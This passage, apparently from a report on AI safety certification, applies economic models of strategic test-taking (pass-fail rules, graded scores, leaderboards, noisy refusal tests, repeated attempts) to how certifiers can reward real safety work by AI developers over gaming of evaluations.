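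The certifier can subtract the average amount of gaming through β₀, so gaming does harm only because some developers are better at it than others. In Frankel and Kartik's example, θ and g are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1. The average squared error is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from reacting too weakly to real differences in safety. The second is the error from gaming. A steeper slope increases this error in two ways, since developers game more and the certifier gives more weight to the points they gain. Halving the slope therefore halves the reward for true safety but cuts the reward for gaming ability to a quarter.

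| Slope β | How the certifier arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It assumes nobody games | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It keeps re-estimating until the slope settles | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It commits to the best slope in advance | 0.29 |
| 0 | It ignores the score | 1.00 |

At a slope of 1, the certifier does no better than if it had ignored the test. If it adjusts to the gaming it sees, it ends up at a slope of 0.68, which is the best response to the scores developers produce. The certifier should instead commit to 0.59, because a slightly lower slope barely affects how well it uses the information but reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

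Keeping that promise is difficult. Once developers have responded to a slope of 0.59, their scores are more reliable, and the certifier would rather use 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes restraint harder, since a college that uses exam scores less than it should will lose out to its rivals. Several auditors of the same AI developers could face the same problem.

This result doesn't necessarily count against pass-fail rules. They are extremely steep at the pass mark, but that did no harm in the earlier case, where unsafe developers couldn't reach the mark. That case assumed that every developer finds gaming equally hard. If abilities differ, a mark that one unsafe developer can't reach may be easy for another, and raising it to exclude the better gamer will also exclude some acceptable developers that are bad at gaming.

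*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the linear model to several measures, which an intermediary combines into one score. The best score gives less weight to measures that some developers can game much better than others, and more weight to other measures so that it remains correct on average. The certifier sees only the combined score, so it can't later restore the weights it would then prefer.

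Suppose an intermediary has a public test and a held-out test that would be equally accurate if nobody gamed them. True safety and the random error in each test have a variance of 1. Gaming ability on the public test has a variance of 25, and nobody can game the held-out test. Equal weights of 1/3 give an average squared error of 0.64. If the certifier sees both results and allows for gaming, it settles on weights of 0.20 for the public test and 0.40 for the held-out test, and the error falls to 0.40. Ball's method changes the weights to about 0.17 and 0.43 and lowers the error only to 0.395. In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from noticing that one test is easier to game.

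Ball also finds that adding randomness to a linear score does not improve it. Random approval helped in the earlier model because the certifier had only two possible decisions. A certifier that can vary its decision smoothly can weaken the incentive to game by using a flatter slope.

### When developers face two tests

A certifier with more than one test must also decide when to hold them. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* considers holding both tests at once, as well as the secret random order that can work when candidates invest.

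If candidates can raise their scores only by investing in real improvement, this too selects everyone able to qualify and nobody else, when each pass mark is set at the true requirement. Separate tests in a known order may fail because a candidate can meet one requirement, pass, and then undo the improvement to meet the other. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse more for a refusal test, then train it to refuse less for a test of whether it answers harmless questions. Running both tests at once on the same version of the model prevents this.

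If candidates can game the tests but not improve, the certifier does best by giving tests in a fixed, known order, with pass marks above the true requirements. The certifier needs the higher marks to exclude unqualified candidates, but they also exclude some qualified ones. More qualified candidates pass if they can prepare for one test at a time. If candidates can also tell the certifier about themselves beforehand, and the certifier chooses the tests based on what they say, it can use a fixed order to approve every qualified candidate and no others.

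The choice of tests also affects whether developers invest in safety or game the tests. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher results can encourage a particular kind of effort, a weighted sum of the results can too.

Suppose a developer can spend a million dollars in one of three ways:

| Spending | Gain on test A | Gain on test B |
|---|---|---|
| Train on newly written harmful requests | 3 points | 3 points |
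| Train on test A's published questions | 5 points | none |
| Train on test B's published questions | none | 5 points |

A certifier that counts only test A encourages gaming, because gaming adds 5 points to that test and investment adds 3. If it averages the two tests, investment adds 3 points and gaming only 2.5. But if investment added only 2 points to each test, the developer could split the money between the two sets of published questions and gain 2.5 on both, so any rule that rewards higher results would favour gaming. Replacing a pass mark with a graded score wouldn't help then, and the certifier would need a test on which investment raises the score more than gaming does.

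### Competing for first place

On a leaderboard, a developer's reward depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. Chen, Zhang and Hardt study this in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). They assume that a benchmark designer first decides how to test, and that competing developers then spend money on post-training (training after a model's main training run) aimed at the benchmark. They ask whether this spending settles into an equilibrium, in which no developer wants to change its budget, and whether the resulting ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

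An invented example shows why both can fail. Developer A's model is one unit safer than B's, first place is worth 1, and each unit of gaming costs 0.5. If A doesn't game, B can overtake it for slightly more than 0.5. If A games by a full unit, B gives up, but then A would rather spend nothing. No pair of fixed budgets is therefore stable. In equilibrium, both developers randomize their spending, and B's less safe model comes first three times out of eight.

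One remedy is for the tester to give every model the same test-specific training before measuring it. A developer that had already done this training would then gain little from it. In a safety test, though, the added training could teach a model to refuse requests that the released version would answer. The test would then measure how well the model can be trained to refuse, not how safe the released version is.

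How a leaderboard combines its tests also affects how much gaming it takes to win. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats tests as voters and models as candidates, so training on a test's questions is like bribing a voter to put one candidate first. Some leaderboards rank models by mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each test, averaged across tests. The paper proves that for these leaderboards, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to rig is computationally hard in the worst case.

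Gordienko and colleagues also counted how many tests a developer would need to train on for its model to come first, assuming that the model would then get a perfect score on those tests without getting worse on others. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, the typical model would need training on 16 subjects if the leaderboard averaged scores, and 44.5 if it used the mean win rate. On a benchmark of 24 reasoning tasks, the figures were 13 and 22. The win rate is harder to rig because a huge gain on one test cannot make up for many small defeats elsewhere. But a model's win rate could change when a rival enters or leaves the leaderboard, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

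### When spending is part investment and part gaming

Most training aimed at a safety test probably makes the model somewhat safer and also inflates its score. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* argues that letting candidates choose between investing and gaming adds nothing to its analysis, but a single training run that does both is a different problem.

Frankel and Kartik come closer by considering the case where the ability to raise a score is itself valuable. A team that is good at improving test results may also be good at fixing real safety problems. In the numerical example above, the certifier should still flatten its rule if this ability makes up less than about 38% of what it is trying to measure. Above that, it should make the rule steeper than the one it would settle on by re-estimating. They also note that a steeper rule can be better if the certifier wants to encourage the effort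 itself.

For pass-fail rules, the balance that determined the best mark for investment can be extended to the mixed case. Suppose that a fixed share λ of every point gained is real, and let R be a developer's reach. The best mark t then satisfies:

(t − (1 − λ)R) · f(t − R) = λ · [F(t) − F(t − R)]

When λ is 1, this is the condition for pure investment. When λ is 0, the mark is R above the acceptable level, as it should be for pure gaming. In the exponential example, the best mark rises from 0.47 to 0.94 if half of each gain is gaming, and to 1.41 if all of it is. If a certifier kept the mark at 0.47 when half of each gain was gaming, about two-thirds of the developers that rose to the mark would pass while still below the acceptable level.

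With developers evenly spread between −2 and 2, the best pass mark is 1.41 whatever share of each gain is real. If half is real, that pass mark gives the certifier a value of 0.625, still more than the 0.59 and 0.51 from the two random rules in the earlier worked example. But none of these papers proves that a pass-fail rule is best when the share is between zero and one, and some other random rule might do better.

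## When every gain in measured safety earns something

In the theorem that favours pass-fail rules, a developer wins or loses one fixed prize. But many rewards for safety grow with the score. A bank may pay more for a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests than for one that refuses 90%, and an insurer may charge the safer model's developer a lower premium. When buyers pay for every gain they can see, a certifier influences developers mainly by choosing what information to show buyers.

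### Scores in a market

The September 2026 version of *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, by Peiran Xiao, analyzes such a market. Every developer starts at zero safety and has an ability θ that only it knows. Raising its model to safety level q costs c(q)/θ, so abler developers face lower costs. For every developer, each further unit of safety costs more than the last. The certifier commits to a rule that turns q into a rating. Competing buyers see only the rating and pay a price equal to the average safety they expect from models with that rating. The certifier wants the highest average safety across all developers, and it can't fine or subsidize anyone.

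Suppose c(q) is q²/2. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a developer maximizes q − q²/(2θ) and so chooses q = θ. For example, a developer with ability θ = 0.6 builds a model with q = 0.6.

If the certifier publishes only scores of 0.8 or more, buyers pay nothing for an unrated model, because a developer whose score stays hidden has no reason to spend anything on safety. Reaching 0.8 earns 0.8 and costs a developer of ability θ 0.32/θ, so it is worthwhile for any developer with an ability of at least 0.4. Developers with abilities between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore score exactly 0.8. Those above 0.8 still rise to their own level, since buyers can see and reward the difference, and those below 0.4 spend nothing on safety.

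This rule sets a minimum standard and reports scores above it, which economists call lower censorship. A pass-fail rule with the same threshold would have the same effect on developers below 0.8, but those who would otherwise score higher would stop at 0.8, because buyers could no longer tell their models from others that passed.

Which rule is better depends on how common able developers are. The table gives average safety for two invented populations, both with abilities from 0.2 to 1. In the first, the ablest developers are five times as common as the least able, and in the second the ratio is reversed. In both, the density of developers changes linearly with ability.

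| Rule | Able developers common | Able developers rare |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for every model | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Best pass-fail rule | 0.80 (pass mark 1.15) | 0.50 (pass mark 0.77) |
| Best minimum standard with scores above it | 0.80 (standard 1.15) | 0.55 (standard 0.40) |

When able developers are common, the certifier should require a score of 1.15, which is higher than even the most able developers would choose if it published exact scores. About 31% of developers give up, and the rest raise their scores to exactly 1.15. Since nobody scores higher, a pass-fail threshold does as well as one that also publishes the scores above it.

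When able developers are rare, too much is lost if the less able give up. The best standard is 0.40, which every developer can reach. It raises the results of those with abilities below 0.40, and the published scores give the others a reason to keep working. A pass-fail rule has only one mark to motivate both groups. Set at 0.77, it makes 35% of developers give up and stops the ablest from going further, and it does slightly worse than exact scores with no standard.

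To see why, suppose the certifier publishes exact scores, except that it reports any score from 0.5 up to but not including 0.7 as 0.5. Developers with abilities between 0.5 and 0.6 lower their scores to 0.5, because scoring above 0.5 now earns nothing extra unless they reach 0.7. Those with abilities between 0.6 and 0.7 raise theirs to 0.7. The average loss in the first group equals the average gain in the second, so hiding the range helps only if the second group is larger.

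The paper proves three general results about average safety:

- If the density of abilities never falls, a pass-fail rule is optimal, and so is a minimum standard with scores above it.
- If the density is log-concave (its logarithm never bends upwards, as with a bell curve), a minimum standard with scores above it is optimal.
- If the density falls throughout and is sufficiently log-convex, which roughly means that middling ability is scarce compared with low and high ability, every optimal rule is partly random.

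The first two results hold when compared with all rules, including random ones. Zapechelnyuk showed in 2020 that, among rules without randomness, a minimum standard with scores above it is best whenever the density has a single peak. Xiao shows when randomness can improve on that. A condition weaker than log-concavity is enough to rule out any improvement, and distributions with long upper tails, such as the lognormal and Pareto, satisfy this condition.

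### Why the density condition points the other way

The pass-fail theorem of Augias and Perez-Richet requires low starting levels to be at least as common as high ones. In Xiao's market, pass-fail rules are best when high ability is at least as common as low ability. The two results need not conflict, because the rewards differ.

As the theorem's worked example showed, a certifier with a single prize can motivate the safest developers only by withholding part of the prize from everyone below them. This loses more than it gains when few developers are near the top.

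A market doesn't limit rewards in this way. A model that scores 0.9 earns 0.9 as soon as buyers see its score, and nobody else earns less as a result. A pass-fail rule hides the score, so it loses the effort that showing the score would have encouraged. It can make up for that loss only if the threshold is high enough to push able developers beyond what they would otherwise have chosen, and only if there are many such developers.

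"High" also means something different in each model. A developer with a high starting level already has a safe AI model and causes the certifier no loss, while a developer with high ability has done nothing yet but can improve with little investment.

For frontier AI, the market result is easier to apply. A distribution with one peak near the acceptable level violates the theorem's condition, but in the market result a single peak in ability favors a minimum standard with scores published above it, unless the density thins out in the unusual way that calls for randomness. The assumption that buyers pay for safety is harder to defend, since much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it. In the example, if buyers paid half as much for each unit of measured safety, every developer would do half as much, but the ranking of the rules would stay the same. Publishing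 scores would have no effect if buyers paid nothing for safety.

### Publishing some scores at random

Random approval means turning away some models that are good enough. Xiao's random rules avoid this because the certifier fails every model below a minimum standard and passes every model above it. The certifier then randomly chooses which passing models' exact scores to publish and reports the others only as "pass".

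When buyers see only that a model passed, they pay a price based on the average safety of passing models. This benefits a developer that barely met the standard, so the certifier can raise the standard without any developer dropping out. A developer with a very safe model would rather have its score published. The certifier can therefore publish the scores of the weakest and strongest passing models more often than those in the middle. Weak developers then invest in moving towards the middle, where their scores are more likely to stay hidden, and strong developers invest in moving away from it. Developers in the middle invest less than they would if all exact scores were published, so the rule is worthwhile only if there are few of them.

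In the paper's worked example, developers' abilities range from 0.01 to 1, and higher abilities are rapidly less common. The best rule without randomness has a standard of 0.02. The best random rule raises the standard to 0.038, and a developer that just meets it earns nearly twice what its model is worth. Average safety rises by only 0.37%, which is probably too little to justify the effort of explaining the rule. In a second example the gain is 10.69%, but about two-thirds of developers are clustered at the very bottom of the range and the rest are spread evenly up to 1. That resembles the earlier case of laggards and leaders, and a certifier would again need good evidence that the gap was real.

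### What each extra grade costs

All the spending in that market makes models safer. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a developer can't change its model's safety and spends money only to prove it. More grades then give buyers more information, but they also give developers more to spend money on.

Rank developers by safety from q = 0, the least safe, to q = 1, the safest. A unit of proof costs the developer at rank q an amount S(q), which is lower for safer developers. If the certifier divides developers into N grades at the ranks q₁, q₂ and so on, the total cost of proof is

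K = Σ L(qⱼ) · [b(mⱼ₊₁) − b(mⱼ)], where L(q) = (the sum of S over all ranks above q) / S(q)

Here mⱼ is the average safety in grade j, and b is what a developer earns when buyers expect that level. The bracketed term is what a developer gains by crossing a boundary between grades. The certifier must demand enough proof to stop developers just below the boundary from crossing it, and every developer above then has to supply that proof. L, which Whitmeyer calls mimicry pressure, is their total cost of doing so.

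Suppose that a developer's safety equals its rank q, that each developer earns an amount equal to the safety buyers expect of it, and that a unit of proof costs 1 − q. L is then (1 − q)/2, which is 1/3 at the lower boundary between three equal grades and 1/6 at the upper one. The grades have average safety levels of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so crossing either boundary earns a developer 1/3 more. The total cost is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.111 for the lower boundary and 1/6 × 1/3 = 0.056 for the upper one. The lower boundary costs twice as much because twice as many developers pay for it, although the safest of them pay little.

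The value of the information depends on how buyers use it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they use a model more when they trust it more, so that a model with expected safety m is worth 4m² to them.

| What the certifier publishes | Value to buyers | Cost of proof | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Exact scores for every model | 1.333 | 0.250 | 1.083 |
| Three equal grades | 1.296 | 0.167 | 1.130 |
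| The same, with the top two grades merged | 1.222 | 0.167 | 1.056 |
| The same, with the bottom two grades merged | 1.222 | 0.083 | 1.139 |
| No label for the bottom half, exact scores above | 1.292 | 0.125 | 1.167 |

Buyers lose the same amount whether the bottom two grades are merged or the top two. Merging the bottom two cuts the cost of proof in half, but merging the top two saves nothing, because the reward for crossing the one remaining boundary rises to 1/2 and developers have to prove more to earn it.

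Whitmeyer proves that exact certification is always too fine at the bottom if costs, earnings and buyers' values change smoothly. In the example, dropping the labels of the bottom tenth saves 0.025 in proof, while buyers lose only 0.0003. The saving is proportional to the size of the unlabelled group and the loss to the cube of that size, so a small enough group is always worth leaving unlabelled. The same holds when only the developer with the highest label wins anything, as on a leaderboard.

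The best design in the example leaves the bottom half unlabelled and publishes exact scores above it. Whitmeyer shows that a design of this kind is optimal if L is convex, buyers' value is convex in expected safety, and developers' earnings are concave in it. The condition on L can hold all the way up the scale only if proof costs the safest developer nothing. That is true in this example, but Whitmeyer elsewhere assumes that it costs every developer something. The proposition is therefore best read as describing a limiting case, while the result about the bottom of the scale is much more general.

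A certifier should use a limited number of grades when telling nearly equal models apart is never worthwhile. For example, if splitting any group smaller than a tenth of developers loses more than it gains, the best design has at most 21 grades by Whitmeyer's theorem.

Xiao's and Whitmeyer's models therefore lead to similar rules for different reasons. In Xiao's, the standard makes developers build safer AI models, while in Whitmeyer's it spares the weakest developers from investing to distinguish themselves from one another. But Whitmeyer's unlabelled products stay on the market. If one unlabelled AI model could help someone build a weapon and another couldn't, buyers and the public would lose far more from the missing label than the theorem allows, because it assumes smooth values. A safety certifier therefore has more reason to bar the unlabelled group than to leave it unsorted.

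### Testing the work or the result

A certifier can also look at what a developer did instead of how its model scored. For instance, it might require the developer to spend a certain amount on outside attempts to break the model's safeguards. *Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025) compares the two approaches in a market where buyers care only about the result.

Suppose one developer gains two points of safety for every million dollars it spends and another gains one. If the pass mark is four points, the first spends two million dollars and the second spends four million. The developer that gains more safety per dollar spends less, which Camboni and Carnehl call coasting. If the certifier instead requires each to spend four million dollars, the first reaches eight points and the second still reaches four.

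However, a certificate that requires only work guarantees nothing about the model, so its value depends on which developers buyers think have earned it. If buyers expect only unproductive developers to pass, they pay little for a certified model, and no developer finds the work worthwhile. A certifier should test only the work if it trusts buyers to be optimistic, but test both the work and the model if it fears this outcome.

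Camboni and Carnehl derive the best pass-fail rule for the cautious certifier. A developer passes by reaching a high level of safety, or by reaching a lower level and also doing a required amount of work. Buyers know that a certified model meets at least the lower level, so they will pay at least what that level is worth to them. The certifier sets the high level so that the most productive developer would still want to pass at that price, which rules out the outcome where nobody invests. The work requirement keeps the developers in between from passing with little work. Even with more than two ratings, the cautious certifier still has to test both safety and work.

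In the model, developers can hide work but cannot fake it. That assumption may be too optimistic for AI, because a developer could spend the required millions on training against published test questions. The certifier would have to check how the developer spent the money, which may be no easier than measuring safety.

### A bonus for the better of two models

Economists wrote these models with schools, appliances and credit scores in mind. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) design a rule for AI developers that combines a threshold with a reward for exceeding it.

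The analysis starts with a pass-fail threshold alone. The regulator approves every model that meets it, safety costs money, and release is worth a different amount to each developer. Developers then either spend exactly enough to meet the threshold or don't take part.

Under the alternative rule, the regulator still approves every model that meets the threshold. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the safer one in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review next time. Developers can't recover what they spend, whether they win or lose, so the contest works like an auction in which every bidder pays. The equilibrium bid is

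b = p + v · F(v) − (the area under F from 0 to v)

where p is the cost of meeting the threshold, v is what the bonus is worth to the developer, and F(v) is the share of rivals to whom it is worth less. F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning, because developers that value the bonus more spend more.

Suppose meeting the threshold costs $50 million, and release and bonus together are worth at most $100 million to any developer. One developer values release at $60 million and another at $48 million, and both value the bonus at $25 million. With the threshold alone, the first spends $50 million and the second doesn't take part. With the bonus, and with values distributed as in the paper's simplest case, each spends about $58.7 million and has a 69% chance of winning the bonus. The second takes part because it expects to come out nearly $7 million ahead.

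In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues find that the bonus raises spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%. Safety itself rises by less than spending if each further point of safety costs more than the last. The increase in spending depends on how much it costs to meet the threshold. In this example, the paper's formulas give an average increase of about 19% when that cost is $25 million, but only 12% when it is $50 million.

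The regulator also has to pay for the bonus, which on average makes up a quarter of what a developer can win. A threshold alone includes no such payment. Any payment of that size would produce some of the increase in participation. The extra spending by developers that would have passed anyway is better evidence for the contest, because a flat payment for passing would give them no reason to exceed the threshold.

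The regulator could give each developer a share of the bonus equal to the share of rivals it beats, instead of using random pairs. The median model would then receive half the bonus. This rule amounts to a minimum standard with a graded reward above it, except that the grade depends on rivals' scores as well as the developer's own.

The analysis assumes that developers test their models on data from the same distribution as the regulator's. This would hold if the regulator asked new questions of a familiar kind, but if it tested new kinds of attack, a developer could spend $58.7 million and still miss the threshold. The model also assumes that compliance spending raises measured compliance at a known rate, and it gives developers no separate option to game the test. If gaming were the cheaper way to beat a rival, the bonus would reward gaming. Bornstein and colleagues leave mismatched data,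 and the design of an evaluation that developers can't evade, to future work.

### A weak threshold on one developer in a chain

Two companies often share the work of making an AI product safe. One builds a general-purpose model, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a field such as medicine or banking. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard for only the specialist can make the final product less safe.

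In the numerical example, the general developer brings the model to a safety level of β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The product earns revenue equal to β₁, and the two companies agree beforehand on the revenue split that maximizes their joint profit.

| Minimum standard | Safety after the general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
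|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A legal standard of 0.49 lets the general developer cut its own safety work and shift the cost to the specialist, even though the product was already at 0.50 without a standard. Without one, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so if the general developer does less, the product is less safe and earns less. Once the law requires 0.49, the specialist has to make up any shortfall. In the paper's case, the general developer also takes 88% of the revenue, which leaves the specialist with no profit.

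The effect can be larger than a fall from 0.50 to 0.49. If the two companies always split the revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that any standard for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers final safety, by up to a quarter. The general developer stops investing, and the specialist does just enough to comply. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard lowers final safety, at least when costs rise with the square of the improvement.

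In this example, standards for both companies can double final safety and raise each company's profit. Both wanted to promise more work from the start, but neither could trust the other to deliver it until the law made the promise credible.

The paper doesn't compare these standards with a graded reward, but its equations allow the comparison. If buyers or a regulator paid 10% more for each unit of final safety, final safety would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, regardless of how the companies split the revenue. A small reward would therefore bring a small improvement, whereas a low standard can do harm. But doubling final safety through the reward alone would mean paying twice as much for every unit, including the safety the companies would have provided anyway.

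## How measurement error and repeated attempts affect each rule

Most of the models so far assume that the certifier measures each AI model exactly. A real test uses a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a slightly different score. This error makes every pass-fail rule random, even if the certifier announced a fixed pass mark. An AI model just below the mark may pass by luck, especially if its developer can try again, and one just above it may fail.

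### From a pass mark to a curve

Suppose a refusal test has n independent prompts and a pass mark of m, and that a model would refuse a share p of all prompts of this kind. Its score varies around p with a standard error of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and its chance of passing is approximately

P(p) = 1 − Φ((m − p)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. The chance is 50% at the pass mark, where the slope of the curve is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. With a perfect test the curve would be a vertical step. With 500 prompts and a pass mark of 95%, an extra point of true refusal near the mark adds about 41 percentage points to the chance of passing.

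For a model truly at 94%, the standard error is 1.06 points and the chance of passing is about 17%. If the developer makes five attempts, each with new prompts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. (The exact binomial figures are about 20% and 67%.) With 5,000 prompts, the chance of passing is about 0.1% per attempt.

Allowing five attempts at 500 prompts each also shifts the whole curve. A model with a true score of 93.8% then has an even chance of passing, so the rule works much like a single test with a pass mark 1.2 points lower. A certifier that expected five attempts could raise the mark to compensate, but a developer that tried only once would then face a harder test than rivals that tried five times.

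Repeated attempts help a developer less if the questions stay the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a test on the same questions changes the prediction noise but not the data noise.

Two hypothetical models both score 94% on average. One refuses every harmful prompt 94% of the time. The other always refuses 94% of prompts and never refuses the rest. Over five runs on the same 500 prompts, the first model has a 61% chance of passing at least once. The second gets the same score on every run, so its chance stays at 17%. If variation between runs and the choice of prompts each contributed half the variance, the chance would be about 44%.

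Real refusals vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a mean flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the study recommends at least ten samples per prompt. Those samples would also reveal a difference in safety between the two invented models that doesn't show in the average. A user who tries each harmful prompt ten times will get an answer to 46% of them from the first model but only 6% from the second.

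### Aiming above or below the mark

Developers that know a test is noisy will no longer aim exactly at the pass mark. Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, studies a candidate who weighs the effort of preparing against the chance of passing. The candidate may aim above the mark to guard against bad luck, or stay below it and hope for good luck. Raising the pass mark slightly can make the candidate switch from the first plan to the second, so performance drops suddenly.

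Bertola's main example uses the same cost curve as the pass-fail theorem, so the theorem's worked example, where the best pass mark is 1.41, can show the effect of measurement error. The error here is 0.15 units, which is about one point on the refusal test and is what 500 prompts would give. With this error, even a developer that aims above the mark may fail, and the effort isn't worthwhile for a developer that starts more than 1.15 below the mark. Developers that start between 0 and 0.26 therefore give up, and the certifier's value falls from 0.75 to 0.71.

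If the certifier lowers the mark to about 1.07, it recovers some of the loss and gets 0.72, still slightly more than the 0.70 that the better of the two random rules achieved with a perfect test. Noise of this size therefore makes a well-placed pass mark only slightly less effective. It also motivates some developers who would do nothing under a perfect test. For example, a developer that starts exactly at the mark adds about 0.31 to protect itself from bad luck.

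Bertola finds that, with normally distributed measurement errors, a more precise test raises performance only for candidates whose chance of passing is between about 16% and 84%. Greater precision lets candidates with a better chance aim closer to the pass mark, and it makes those with a worse chance less likely to pass by luck. When candidates differ in ways the certifier can't see, the pass mark that maximizes average performance leads some to aim above it and others below it.

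Bertola looks for this pattern in an economics exam with 22 questions and a pass mark of 12 points. Two overlapping bell curves fit the scores well, with about a third of students centred on 6.8 points and the rest on 13.2. A single bell curve fits worse, but not badly enough to be ruled out at the 5% level. Even if there are two groups, they could be weak and strong students, none of them aiming above or below the mark. The exam is better evidence that precision improves slowly as questions are added. Going from 22 questions to 33 would cut the standard error only from about 10 percentage points to 8.

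The failure rate is also a poor measure of how strict a test is. Bertola shows in *Equilibrium Failure Rates in Tests of Endogenous Competence* that if each extra unit of competence requires the same investment and the reward for passing is fixed, raising the pass mark leaves the failure rate unchanged, because candidates raise the competence they aim for by the same amount.

### Who takes a noisy test

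If the reward for passing a test is large enough, taking it is worthwhile even when the chance of passing is small. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a drug regulator approves 5% of ineffective drugs, and approval is worth a billion dollars. A company that knows its drug is useless still has an expected profit of $40 million from running the trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that a regulator which ignores this incentive may attract many worthless products, which would then make up a larger share of its approvals. AI developers have a similar incentive, because testing a finished model costs little compared with what a release can earn.

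In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the company chooses how much data to submit. A company whose product is below the required standard always submits the smallest sample allowed, because more data would make it more likely to fail. On the refusal test, the model at 94% would pass 44% of the time with 100 prompts (by an exact binomial calculation), compared with 20% with 500. The certifier should therefore choose the number of prompts itself.

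In Hossain and colleagues' model, a stricter standard keeps weak products away. *Equilibrium Self-Selection in Pass-Fail Tests* (Bertola, 2026) reaches the opposite result for an optional test whose rewards depend on what employers infer from a pass or a fail. As a difficult test gets harder, it can become more attractive to unproductive candidates who will probably fail, likely because employers learn little about a candidate from a failure when nearly everyone fails. A compulsory test before release resembles Hossain and colleagues' model, since failing earns nothing. A voluntary certificate is closer to Bertola's, so its certifier can't rely on difficulty alone to discourage weak applicants.

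### Noise in a graded score

A single noisy score is right on average, but the best of several is on average too high. For a model truly at 94%, the best of five scores, each on 500 new prompts, averages about 95.2%, an overstatement of 1.2 points. With 5,000 prompts per attempt, the overstatement is 0.4 points. This error matters little to buyers who care only about the difference between 90% and 95%, but it can easily reverse the order of two models with similar true scores.

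Noise has less effect on effort when every point earns the same reward. An extra point of true safety then raises the expected reward by the same amount whether the model is lucky or unlucky. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use this kind of reward to work out how much weight each item in a benchmark should get. A developer divides its effort among activities such as pretraining and fine-tuning, and its best choice is

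a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv

where v lists the weights on the items, A converts effort into expected scores, and C describes the cost of effort. Noise does not appear in this formula. It matters only because developers dislike risk, and a heavily weighted noisy item makes their reward less certain. A designer that counts this burden as a cost should choose the weights

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Here w is the social value of a point on each item, Σ is the noise, r is the developer's aversion to risk, and M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ measures how far scores rise in response to the weights. For a single item with improvability x and noise s, this becomes

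v* = xw/(x + rs)

Suppose w, r and s are all 1. An item that developers can improve easily, with x = 4, gets a weight of 0.8, while one that is hard to improve, with x = 0.25, gets 0.2. Rewarding progress on the harder item mostly exposes developers to luck. Cutting that item's noise to a quarter would raise its weight to 0.5. If developers didn't mind risk, both items would get their full weight of 1, regardless of noise.

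This seems to contradict Ball's advice to give less weight to measures that some developers can game much better than others, but Haupt and colleagues treat each gain on an item as valuable in itself. If only a quarter of each point were a real improvement, w would fall to 0.25 and the weight on the easy item would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. A certifier therefore has to know why scores on an item are easy to improve before giving it more weight.

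Haupt and colleagues also estimate how much items differ, using small open models and questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve about half the items, at a median cost of $8,500. For the items where pretraining was cheapest, the median cost was $250,000. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, had about three times as much noise between training runs as MMLU, after adjustment for difficulty. None of these are safety tests, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters, but differences this large suggest that equal weights are rarely the best choice.

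When two developers compete for a prize, a number that can be negative replaces r in the formula. When it is negative, noisier items can deserve more weight. This happens when the prize is large compared with the noise, because the contest then pushes developers to spend more than the improvement is worth, and more luck in the result weakens that incentive.

### Entering many variants

A developer can also get several attempts by entering near-identical models under different names. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies leaderboards on which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. If n developers have equally good models and one of them enters k copies, that developer's chance of coming first is k/(k + n − 1). With ten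 developers, five copies raise that chance from 10% to 36%.

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps any developer that has a real but uncertain chance of winning. They also ran simulations that treated the published scores from Arena, a large leaderboard of this kind, as the models' true quality. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were largest where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes, and among models with similar scores. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

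They propose that each developer rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match the higher-ranked model's. The developer must therefore choose its top model before it knows which copy will score highest by chance, and in the simulations the average gain from copying fell to about zero. The same idea would work for a safety test if a developer could enter five versions but had to name in advance the one whose result counts. However, a developer that can add copies one at a time could see each result and then rank a new copy above those that scored poorly.

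### Comparing the repairs

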